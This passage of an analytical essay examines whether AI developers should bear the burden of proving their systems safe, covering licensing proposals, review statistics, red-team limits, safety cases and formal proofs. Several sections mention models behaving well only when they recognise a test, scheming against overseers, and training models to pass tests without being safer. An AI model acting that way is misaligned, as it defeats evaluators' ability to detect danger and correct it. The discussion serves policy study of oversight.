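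Malgieri and Pasquale illustrate the harm of waiting with two Italian cases from early 2023. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, after people had been using them for some time. Malgieri and Pasquale thought the authority was right. But many users had come to depend on the products and were distressed to lose them, so by then both blocking the products and leaving them available would cause harm.

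Under Malgieri and Pasquale's scheme, a licence covers a particular purpose. In one of their examples, machine learning detected tiny tremors in the mouse movements of people who had searched Bing extensively for information about Parkinson's disease. Malgieri and Pasquale would license doctors to use this finding for early diagnosis, but deny it to companies that would use it to discriminate. They suggest that facial recognition might be acceptable for finding terrorists, but not for fining speeding drivers or catching benefit fraud. The software could work equally well in each case. The regulator has to decide whether the purpose justifies using it, and can do so without understanding how the model works internally.

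Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC, three US organisations that campaign on technology and civil rights, published the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* in August 2023. It would ban predictive policing, social scoring, emotion recognition, facial recognition in public places, and fully automated hiring and firing. At every stage of development, companies would have to prove that their other large models and automated decision systems were not harmful. They would document foreseeable harms, show that the product worked as advertised, and, once regulators gave approval, publish a version of their documents in a federal database. Independent auditors with full access to the data would then check the product's effects on civil rights and privacy every year.

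The three groups distrusted any scheme that relied mainly on audits, especially if the company audited itself or hired the auditor. The US government took up part of their argument in March 2024, in a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* quoted the groups' demand that companies prove their products harmless. NTIA's own position was that AI companies should be responsible for proving that their systems perform as claimed and in a trustworthy manner. A company could meet the first requirement by claiming less, but it would still have to prove that its system performs in a trustworthy manner.

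Safety proposals rarely address whether a product works at all. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) criticises AI policy for concentrating on harm and taking the benefits for granted, while the FDA judges safety and effectiveness together. The institute, a US research group critical of the large technology companies, expects some AI products to fail a test of effectiveness. Researchers often cannot reproduce published results in machine learning, and some fields have no method for confirming the benefits that sellers promise. Testing effectiveness can also simplify a regulator's work. If a hiring tool cannot pick out good employees, there is no reason to accept any discrimination from it, so the regulator does not have to decide how much would be tolerable.

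The institute also responds to the point that developers lack the knowledge to prove their models safe. It argues that drug companies learned much of what they know about how drugs work because they had to produce evidence to get approval. A burden of proof could likewise make AI companies invest in understanding their models. This research would take time, however, and regulators would still have to decide on models submitted before it succeeded.

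### Five differences from the safety proposals

| | AI ethics proposals | AI safety proposals |
|---|---|---|
| What must the developer show? | The product works, treats people fairly and has an acceptable purpose | The risk of catastrophe stays below a limit |
| For which use? | One stated use, such as screening job applicants | Everything people might do with a general model, and sometimes its training and internal use |
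| By what measure? | Selection rates, error rates, accidents per mile, compliance with existing law | Estimated probabilities, tests of dangerous abilities, evidence from inside the model |
| To whom? | A regulator, and often the public too | A regulator with expert staff or outside auditors |
| What counts as failure? | A measurable disparity, a useless product or an unacceptable purpose | A rare disaster, or a gap in the argument that it will not happen |

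There are exceptions on both sides. Wasil and colleagues counted a large increase in discrimination as one of their risks and set a threshold for it. Tutt's classification of algorithms ends with systems that could repeatedly improve themselves.

The ethics side wants more people to see the evidence because the buyer of an AI system is often not the person it affects. AI Now calls the buyers "users" and the people they apply the system to "subjects". An employer may be happy with a screening tool that cuts its costs even when applicants have good reason to object, so customer satisfaction is poor evidence that the tool is harmless. Malgieri and Pasquale want companies to publish their justification, or at least a summary, so that the public can challenge it.

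### A hiring tool and a general model

Tutt's standard for hiring tools comes from US guidelines on employee selection. Under these guidelines, regulators generally regard a test as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a tool recommends 30% of the men who apply and 27% of the women, the women's rate is 90% of the men's, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

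Whether the developer has proved this depends on how many people it tested. With 200 men and 200 women, the result could easily be due to luck. At 95% confidence, the developer could say only that the true ratio is above about 69%, which is not enough. With 2,000 of each and the same selection rates, the lower limit rises to about 83% and the tool passes. A regulator can check this arithmetic without knowing how the tool works, and a developer that fails because its sample was too small can test more people.

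The method needs many applications when a group is small. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, finding 2,000 of its members takes 100,000 applications. Selection rates also don't measure mistakes. To find the error rates for each group, someone has to know which applicants would have done the job well. An employer can later review the people it hired, but to learn about those it turned away, it has to hire some of them anyway or have someone assess them separately. Still, these are ordinary research problems that the developer can solve with time and money.

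A developer can run a conventional scoring program on past applications, but has no such records for showing that a general-purpose model will not cause a disaster in the year after its release. Users will give the model tasks that nobody has listed, and other companies will connect it to tools that the developer has never seen. Ten times as many test questions would reduce the uncertainty about similar questions, but would reveal little about very different ones. A scoring program also treats a test application exactly like a real one, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was in a test.

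The contrast is weaker when the hiring tool is built on a general model, because the model's supplier might replace it with a new version that ranks applicants differently. Malgieri and Pasquale mention a study in which ChatGPT became significantly worse at identifying prime numbers. A licence could rest on tests of a product that has since changed, which is one reason to require the regular audits and licence renewals they suggest. AI Now wants developers of general models to document them, including the training data, because otherwise nobody can properly evaluate the products built on them.

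### Contested values and late harms

More data will not settle every dispute about the hiring tool either. Suppose that, by the employer's own measure, 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants are qualified. A tool that never made a mistake would recommend women at 60% of the men's rate and fail the four-fifths test. To pass, it would have to reject some qualified men or recommend some unqualified women. But the employer's measure may be unfair, for instance if it rewards applicants for never having taken a career break. Malgieri and Pasquale accept that accurate decisions can still be unjust, which is why accuracy is only one of their requirements. Someone must still make a value judgment about which kind of fairness the developer has to prove.

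The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required companies to reduce the risks from high-risk systems "as far as possible" and then judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The European Parliament's amendments added considerations of reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, supported the Parliament's approach, although the Commission's wording sounds more protective.

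Their evidence came from medical devices, where the Commission had insisted that companies reduce risks as far as possible, regardless of cost. The bodies that certify devices reported that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk and start selling. Some consultants advised their clients to put any cost calculations in a separate document. Companies inevitably still weighed safety against money, but they had a reason to keep that reasoning out of the safety file. This is a problem for a rule that depends on a regulator reading the developer's argument, because an unlimited standard of proof may leave the regulator with less honest evidence than a moderate one would.

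Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that judgments about acceptable risk unavoidably involve values, so regulators and the people affected should have a say in them. They worry that the organisations that write technical standards would have a great deal of influence over these judgments, because under the drafts most companies would certify their own systems against those standards.

The final EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets no numerical limit for acceptable bias or loss of privacy, according to Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026). Developers make the first choices about these harms, and standards bodies and regulators are supposed to work out acceptable levels over time. A company with the burden of proof under such a law may measure these harms very well and still not know whether their levels are acceptable.

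Some harms also appear too late for a test before release to catch. Replika's users became attached to it over months of conversation, and an authority examining the product beforehand would have had to predict this. If hundreds of employers buy the same hiring tool and it wrongly marks someone down, that person may fail to get an interview anywhere in the industry. The tool could still pass a test at a single company, because the test would not reveal this harm.

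The ethics side has no better method than the safety side for proving that general-purpose models are safe. AI Now says that FDA-style approval works best for finished applications, and that applying it to foundation models, the general models that companies build other products on, raises "potentially intractable" problems. Somebody would have to identify all the possible harms in advance. AI Now suggests that financial regulators' handling of systemic risk may be a better guide. The year before, *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, had explored FDA-style oversight for these models. The Zero Trust framework says that a disease-detection tool, an applicant-screening tool and a general language model all need proof before release, with very different tests for each. It does not describe a test that would provide that proof for the language model.

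The ethics version therefore avoids much of the verification problem as long as the claim is narrow. Banning a purpose avoids it completely, because the regulator needs no evidence about how well the system works. But licensing hiring tools, medical tools and credit scoring one by one does not establish that the underlying model is safe, and a company can use that model internally without applying for any of these licences.

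### Whether catastrophe is a distraction

The two camps clashed openly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper criticizing large language models. Three of the paper's authors, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected. As Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Mitchell complained that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She also thought the letter took questionable ideas for granted, and said ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

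Her first complaint is about measurement, and safety researchers have partly addressed it by proposing limits on computation. Her second is about priorities. A developer could satisfy the regulator that its model will not help anyone build a biological weapon, but that proof would not protect job applicants if the developer then sold the model to employers as a screening tool that discriminates.

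Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC also accused industry leaders of playing up the risk of extinction and asking Congress for a new agency in order to delay accountability, when the government could already enforce laws on discrimination, consumer protection and competition. In April 2026, Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of AI Now, expressed similar suspicion about a policy paper in which OpenAI appeared to welcome more oversight. She said the company had "lobbied very successfully" for an administration that was aggressively deregulating AI, according to a quotation on AI Now Institute's *Related Press* page.

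The charge of delay is more convincing against companies than against campaigners such as Wasil, who wanted binding rules immediately. The Future of Life Institute has also rejected the idea that governments must choose between limiting present harms and limiting future ones. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, which it wrote with the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, argued that regulating AI now would do both. The paper supported federal licensing for general-purpose AI and for high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models.

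Safety researchers also complain about priorities. Druzin and colleagues point out that existing rules cover matters such as privacy, discrimination and consumer safety but do not directly address extinction. The ethics side's best evidence is measured outcomes, but nobody would survive extinction to measure it. This reply is strong if extinction is reasonably likely, and much weaker for someone who shares Mitchell's doubts about that premise.

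A licensing authority that reviewed both hiring tools and general models would need different staff for each. Statisticians and discrimination lawyers could check a hiring tool's selection rates with methods they already know. To review a general model, the authority would need people who could judge a developer's argument about behaviour nobody has yet observed.

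## The objection that the regulator inherits the same problem

Requiring developers to prove safety only works if a public authority can judge their proof. Critics doubt that it can. According to their relocation objection, the rule moves the verification problem from the developer to the reviewer without making it easier. In steps, it runs:

1. People cannot yet reliably tell a safe advanced AI system from a dangerous one.
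2. Moving the burden of proof improves neither the evidence nor anyone's ability to interpret it.
3. A regulator understands the system no better than its developer does.
4. So the regulator cannot reliably tell safe systems from dangerous ones either. It must refuse nearly all of them, or approve some without knowing whether they are dangerous.

### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

In 2023 Wasil called for developers to prove their models safe, and talked about showing safety beyond a reasonable doubt. One reader replied that the most obvious reading of such a rule was "all AI development is banned". He didn't know what a proof of safety would look like and, as far as he could tell, nobody else did either. He thought the rule would make sense if people already knew that some types of model were safe, because a developer could then show that it was building one of those.

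If officials did not enforce the rule literally, he also expected them to soften it. A company might submit a six-thousand-page "proof" to a government bureau, and the main effect would be that only companies with compliance departments could develop AI. Or it might prove something narrow, such as that its model never produces a racial slur. He doubted either would have much to do with safety.

Wasil answered that his rule seemed quite different from a ban, but whether it is depends on the standard of proof. Another reader suggested calling the rule a "burden of evidence" and predicted that in practice a company would report that it had spent a certain amount on attacking its own model and found no problems. Companies can meet that standard, but it is very close to the practice Wasil wanted to replace.

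Supporters concede much of the critics' starting point. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil admitted that experts do not know how to show affirmative safety and concluded that companies might have to find new methods. Until somebody finds one, the rule bans the very large training runs it covers, a consequence both accept.

In late 2025, the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate on whether to prohibit superintelligence. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that regulators do not usually make companies prove a negative. The US Federal Aviation Administration asks for statements that engineers can check, for instance that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than proof that a plane will never crash. Ball wondered what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything. He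 also feared that a regulator with such broad powers would attract other demands, like proof that a model will not put anyone out of work, and that established businesses would use these demands to block competition.

Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that a company would only have to show that the harms were small enough, as an aircraft maker does when it states the average number of flight hours before a failure. But an aircraft maker can measure how often parts fail over thousands of hours of testing, and an AI developer has no such record for catastrophes.

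### Proof before training

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a future in which the US government runs a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Technical staff would have to present a safety case to a board of experts before training begins, after the main phase of training, before the project uses the model internally, and before it gives the model access to more systems or data. Before training, the board would have no model to examine. A supermajority of the board would have to approve going ahead at each point. If the staff could not make the case, the project would stop, even if only because nobody yet knew how to make one.

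Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should keep strictly to this rule. She also thinks people may be able to train very advanced models before they can make watertight safety cases for them, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. She quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which said that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today".

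A pause helps if researchers can use the time to learn what they need, but the missing evidence might only come from the kind of model that the rule forbids. Ball argued in the debate that researchers would have to build at least large parts of superintelligence in a constrained setting to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that, and he thought such a monopoly could be dangerous too. The project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes would be a monopoly of this kind.

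Developers can get around part of the problem by making more modest claims. Before training, a company can already show how well it protects its computers, who will watch the training run and who can stop it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also allows for claims about marginal safety, which compare a new system with an existing one. A developer might argue that its next model will be only slightly more capable than a model already in use, and promise to stop and test it along the way. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's policy called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. (Effective compute is the amount of computation, adjusted for improvements in training methods.)

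Marginal claims are only as reliable as the forecasts they depend on. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that abilities may jump suddenly, so a regulator that approves many small steps may approve a large one without realizing it at the time. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls for earlier tests and for better forecasts of a model's abilities before it is trained.

### What a passed review is worth

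A simple example with invented numbers shows what a regulator can learn from a review. Suppose 1,000 AI models are reviewed and 100 of them are dangerous. Of the safe models, 90% pass. The table compares a good review, which 10% of dangerous models pass, with a weak one, which 80% of them pass.

| | Good review | Weak review |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 810 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
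| Chance of danger after a pass | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 50% | 18% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 9 | 1.125 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a safe model is to pass than a dangerous one. Before the review, each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Passing the good review lowers that chance considerably, while passing the weak one hardly changes it.

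Neither review comes close to the 1-in-100,000 limit that Wasil and colleagues gave as an illustration for the worst risks. To lower a 10% probability of danger to that limit, a safe model would have to be about 11,000 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If safe models passed 90% of the time, the review could let through only about one dangerous model in 12,000.

Moving the burden of proof changes none of these figures. The regulator has the same models and test results, and the burden affects only what it does with them. With the weak review, a regulator that tolerates a 5% risk must block all 1,000 models, because even those that pass are too risky. One that tolerates 10% releases 890 models, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones, so a modest change in the threshold decides whether the regulator blocks every model or releases most of them. With the good review, the choice of threshold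 matters much less, because any threshold between 1.2% and 50% leads the regulator to release the same 820 models, of which 10 are dangerous. But a limit of 1 in 100,000 blocks every model under either review.

The starting figure matters as much as the quality of the review. Ball put the chance that AI takes control and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments do not regulate. Both estimates were about AI as a whole, but if a regulator used them as the chance that a particular system was dangerous, it would need a likelihood ratio of about 10 to get from Ball's figure to 1 in 100,000, and about 900,000 to get there from Tegmark's. The good review would almost be enough for a regulator starting from Ball's figure.

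*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how much evidence standard sets of test prompts can provide. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model does so half as often. The acceptable model is then only about 1.3 times as likely as the dangerous one to give no harmful answers on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used set. By the paper's formula, a likelihood ratio of 11,000 would require about 18,600 prompts without a harmful answer. If harmful answers were ten times rarer, it would require about 186,000, more than the 100,000 that the paper treats as feasible. Rescoring the results or combining them differently cannot yield more information.

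Skilled attackers can find harmful behaviour far more effectively than a fixed list of prompts. The paper gives the example of an attack campaign that draws harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A model's survival of this campaign has a likelihood ratio of 9, the same as passing the good review above. If the campaigns were independent, surviving five in a row would have a ratio of about 59,000, more than enough for the 1-in-100,000 limit, and an acceptable model would manage it about 59% of the time. The weak review would need about 80 independent repetitions, and almost no acceptable model would pass them all. A very demanding threshold could therefore be met in principle, if the tests are good and do not all fail for the same reason.

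### Adding reviewers

A government might hope to make up for weak tests by appointing more experts. The Condorcet jury theorem seems to support this. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors' errors are independent, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows.

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, show why the theorem fails when everyone looks at the same file. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the same hair, and adding jurors does not make it less misleading. In their model, a larger jury gets closer to the best possible reading of the evidence, but its chance of reaching the right verdict never exceeds the chance that the evidence points to it. The published version (2004) proves that if the standard of proof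 is high enough, a jury of any size may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Suppose a model has passed the weak review because its test results were clean. A second expert who reads the same results will also find them clean, so the chance that the model is dangerous stays at 9%. Running the weak tests again, with independent errors, would lower it only to about 8%. Two independent passes on the good review would lower it from 10% to about 0.14%.

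Independent tests are hard to arrange. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises that it is being tested, five teams using five different methods may all get the same misleading result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* similarly argues that when a model follows a single strategy in every test, that strategy limits what all the tests together can reveal.

A second reader of a safety case is still useful because the first may have misread it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) predicts that outside reviewers will counter confirmation bias and conflicts of interest. This partly answers the claim that a regulator understands the system no better than its developer, because even if that is true, the regulator has less reason to want a particular answer.

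### Safety cases that nobody understands

The jury model assumes that the reviewers understand what they are reading. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case may no longer be evidence that its writers understood the system. Companies are under pressure to decide quickly, and they increasingly use AI to write documents, which can look coherent without anyone having thought them through. A regulator could then receive a polished argument that neither its own staff nor the developer's understands.

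Barrett and colleagues propose two additions to the safety case. The first, an "Understanding Basis", explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. Its writers must show that the argument is coherent and based on evidence, and that its simplifications are "true enough" for the purpose. They also compare the argument with outside sources and explain any disagreement.

The other document is a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. The claim covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it, and revise it. Suggested tests include defending the safety case without help from AI and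 responding to an AI-written argument that sounds plausible but contains a logical flaw.

Nobody can master every part of a large safety case, so decision-makers may rely on other people's understanding if they say where they do so and why they trust those people. They also list what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. If the decision depends on something they do not understand, they must learn it, justify relying on someone else, or not make the decision.

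Barrett and colleagues tested this on two scenarios. In the main one, a team of four spent 12 weeks playing the safety experts and decision-makers of RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to write its software with a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The team began with a safety case published by Google DeepMind, which argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge of it. The safety case fit RobotCorp poorly because it covered use inside Google, under Google's own oversight, and because reviewers had taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. It also had unresolved defeaters, which are specific doubts that undermine a step in the argument unless they are answered.

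The team responded by adding controls around the coding agent and changing the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in developing the controls and gathering evidence. Barrett and colleagues see this as a success because the method led to a better system and a better decision. The change also suggests how hard the original decision was. The team's safety case aimed for a 1-in-10,000 limit, and one of its open defeaters was that nobody had derived that number.

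In the second scenario, the team stress-tested the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superintelligence. Because no superintelligent system exists, the team had to reason about a general type of system and rely more on theory and indirect evidence. It still sketched an Understanding Basis and identified some of the less well-supported parts of the argument.

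The team devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, which was the most important thing to check, but nobody took them in the trials. The team also had no evidence that RobotCorp's new controls would work, and did not analyse the risk that would remain. So people can produce these documents, but it is not yet clear that the documents show whether someone understands a system.

Barrett and colleagues also leave open how long a chain of trust can be. A chief executive might rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. A minister who signs a licence would rely on others in much the same way. The method would at least record the gaps, and a regulator could count them against the developer.

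### What moving the burden does change

Defenders of the rule can grant that shifting the burden of proof to developers doesn't make a given piece of evidence easier to judge. They reply that critics treat the evidence as fixed, but the rule affects who produces it, how much of it there is, and what the regulator does when it is missing.

The most direct effect of requiring developers to prove safety is that they must pay for enough evidence to convince someone else, instead of leaving outsiders to fund their own tests to prove danger. Tegmark guessed that leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, and said that drug companies spend far more on trials and safety because they cannot sell a drug without them. He expected the same incentive to make AI companies race to meet the standard first.

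Making companies pay for evidence is not always worthwhile. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) modelled a party that does research to persuade an evaluator, as a drug company does with a regulator. They found that when information is costly enough, society does better to let the party doing the research make the decision. For AI, this is an argument against requiring approval if good evidence would be extremely expensive and the likely harm moderate.

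The rule also affects what developers disclose. *Certified Safe* observes that they are not very forthcoming with safety information because the industry is largely unregulated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an OECD analysis of 20 organisations found that few disclose their full methods. A preliminary check of nine public documents for *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. In its report on Claude 2, for example, Anthropic said that four of 328 test prompts had produced a harmful response. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody outside the company can work out how often a user would have received one.

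A regulator cannot calculate a likelihood ratio for a test without knowing how often it catches models that really are dangerous. Laboratories often build such models for comparison, but almost none publish how often their tests catch them. If the burden of proof is on the developer rather than its critics, the missing number is the developer's problem, and the regulator can refuse to count the test until the developer supplies it.

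Over time, the rule could also push companies to research better tests, which would make the weak review more like the good one. Companies might also fix their riskiest models before submitting them, or not submit them at all. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, instead of 100, a model that passed even the weak review would have about a 0.9% chance of being dangerous.

The incentive can also backfire, because a company gains from passing the review whether or not its model is safe. If developers learned to train models that do well on the tests without being safer, dangerous models might pass as often as safe ones, and passing would not be evidence of safety. Some readers of Wasil's post worried that catching a capable model that is trying to deceive its testers may be harder than training an honest one. If the law defined proof as passing outside tests, companies might have little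 reason to work on better training. Wasil replied that regulators should be flexible, and might accept evidence about how a company trained a model in place of test results.

Ball doubted that regulators would stay flexible. His example was the Food and Drug Administration, whose trials measure average effects in large groups. He thought this approach suited modern medicine badly because many diseases need treatments tailored to the individual. He also thought the trials were hard to change because people and companies depend on them.

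The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests that when the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, the assessor should ask whether the same action would be justified under each. Suppose that testers cannot tell whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Letting a few vetted hospitals use it under supervision might be reasonable either way, while a public release is reasonable only if the model cannot help. The developer would be limited to the supervised trial if it had the burden of proof, but could release the model publicly if critics had the burden.

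In the earlier example, the weak review passes 810 safe models and 80 dangerous ones. Blocking all the models is better than relying on this review if a dangerous release does more than about ten times as much harm as a safe release does good. The good review passes the same 810 safe models but only 10 dangerous ones, so the harm would have to be more than 81 times as great. The harm from a faulty hiring tool might be too small to justify a ban at either threshold, but the harm from a model that could cause a pandemic would easily exceed both.

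## Whether a reviewer can check an argument they could not have written

The relocation objection assumes that a regulator who understands an AI system no better than its developer cannot judge the developer's proof of safety. Defenders of the rule reply that checking an answer can be far easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trial takes 23 divisions, one for each prime number up to 83, but confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference becomes enormous for larger numbers. If safety arguments worked the same way, a regulator with a small staff could check the work of a rich company, or even of an AI system more capable than any person.

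A reviewer can often check an argument that a model is dangerous even if they could not have written it. If a critic finds a prompt that makes the model do something terrible, anyone can confirm this by running the prompt. But the developer claims that no such prompt exists, and no single test can show that. Many harmless answers in a row are not enough either, because the next prompt could still produce a harmful one. For example, the Pólya conjecture, a 1919 claim about prime factors, holds for every whole number from 2 to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one.

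Mathematicians can prove that something does not exist. Formal proof, in which a computer checks every step, is therefore the best case for the view that reviewers can check arguments they could not have written.

### How a computer checks a proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Nobody could prove it by testing every case, because there are infinitely many. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but reviewers found a serious gap, which he and Richard Taylor took about a year to close. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the version he published in 1995 was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

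A proof assistant such as Lean replaces this expert reading with a mechanical check. The author, who may be a person or an AI, writes the definitions, the theorem and every step in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, or from earlier results, by one of a fixed set of rules. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might go like this:

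1. Define a number as even if it equals 2 × k for some whole number k.
2. Take any two even numbers, 2 × k and 2 × m.
3. Their sum, 2 × k + 2 × m, equals 2 × (k + m) by the distributive law.
4. Since k + m is a whole number, the sum fits the definition of even.

A proof assistant's kernel rejects a proof if any line does not follow by the rule cited for it. The author's skill and honesty don't affect the check, nor does it matter whether the author is a person or a machine. A reader who trusts the kernel and the axioms needs to read only the definitions and the theorem, not the proof.

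In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days, working largely on their own from mathematicians' published arguments. The proof has about 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour, full time, would need more than six years to finish it.

Checking Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did not require anyone to follow the argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was already leading a five-year, £1 million project to formalise the theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he reported that he had compiled Anthropic's code, run a separate checking tool on it and found that it "checks out". The main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, and earlier computer-checked work covers the smaller exponents.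 The check needed a lot of computing, because the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's whole mathematics library, on a machine with 96 processor cores.

The agents could have proved an easier statement and called it Fermat's Last Theorem. 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic checked for this with a program that compared the theorem the agents had proved with the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem already in Lean's library. The two statements matched exactly, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

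The following month the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large class of mathematical symmetries. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the team found a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems on which the classification depends, and had to prove that theorem another way.

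These results show that in mathematics, a reviewer can now confirm an argument that is far too long to read, even when an AI wrote it. Whether this helps a regulator depends on how much of a safety case a developer can write in a formal language like Lean.

### What a correct proof can leave out

Suppose the proof about even numbers mistakenly defined an even number as 3 × k. Every later step would still work with 3 in place of 2, because the sum of two multiples of three is also a multiple of three. The kernel would accept the proof that "the sum of two even numbers is even", and only a person who read the definition would notice that the theorem was about multiples of three.

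This danger is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line and uses words whose meaning mathematicians agree on. It is much greater for AI safety. A neural network is a long calculation, so people can prove some things about it. For instance, they can sometimes prove that an image classifier will give a particular picture the same label after any change smaller than a certain size. This is useful, but it doesn't cover a rotated picture or a dirty camera lens, which can cause larger changes.

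"This model will not help anyone make a biological weapon" is harder still, because nobody has a formula for it. A definition of "help" would have to account for what the person already knows, what else they can find and what equipment they own. If the definition is too narrow, the developer can prove its model safe even though the model can still help a terrorist. A proof checker cannot detect this specification gap, the difference between what a formal statement covers and what people wanted it to cover.

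### AI with guaranteed safety

Some researchers still think formal proof is the right foundation for advanced AI. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued, in *Provably safe systems*, that people could safely use machines much cleverer than themselves if the machines had to supply proofs that a simple program could check. A larger group that included both of them, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, developed the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They proposed three components:

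- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world outside it.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate may give a probability instead of a certainty.

This would divide the work sensibly between developer and regulator. The developer, or its AI, would do the hard work of finding the proof. The regulator would run the checker and spend its time on the world model and the specification, which people have to be able to read and debate.

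The world model is the weak point of a safety proof. Suppose a certificate shows that, within the world model, the chance of a disaster is at most 1 in 100,000. A reviewer is 99% sure that the model leaves out nothing important, but would put the chance of disaster at 10% if something important were missing. The overall chance is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1 in 1,000. That is a hundred times the figure on the certificate, and nearly all of it comes from the reviewer's 1% doubt. To lower it, the reviewer would need more confidence in the world model, which has to come from observation and scientific judgment rather than a better proof.

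Andrew Dickson made a broader version of this criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He pointed out that proofs are about symbols, while models of physical things are approximations. Approximations are good enough for building a bridge. But he doubted that anyone could model the disasters that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, in enough detail, or collect the necessary data, because they involve so much biology and human behaviour.

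Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be complete if it is cautious, for instance if it treats every unfamiliar molecule as poisonous. They can also start with narrow tasks, such as running an electricity grid. Engineers already have good equations for the grid, and "keep the frequency between these two values" is easy to write in a formal language. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed such work with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. But a more cautious world model also rules out more actions that are in fact harmless, and a general-purpose assistant that is allowed to do only what someone can prove harmless might not be able to do much.

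Long formal proofs used to take experts many years to write, and the proofs of 2026 removed that obstacle to the programme. They did little about the other two components, because both theorems had statements that mathematicians settled long ago and neither needed a model of the physical world. Developers still rely mainly on other kinds of evidence, so for now a regulator will mostly have to judge arguments that a computer cannot check.

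### Four reasons to think a model is safe

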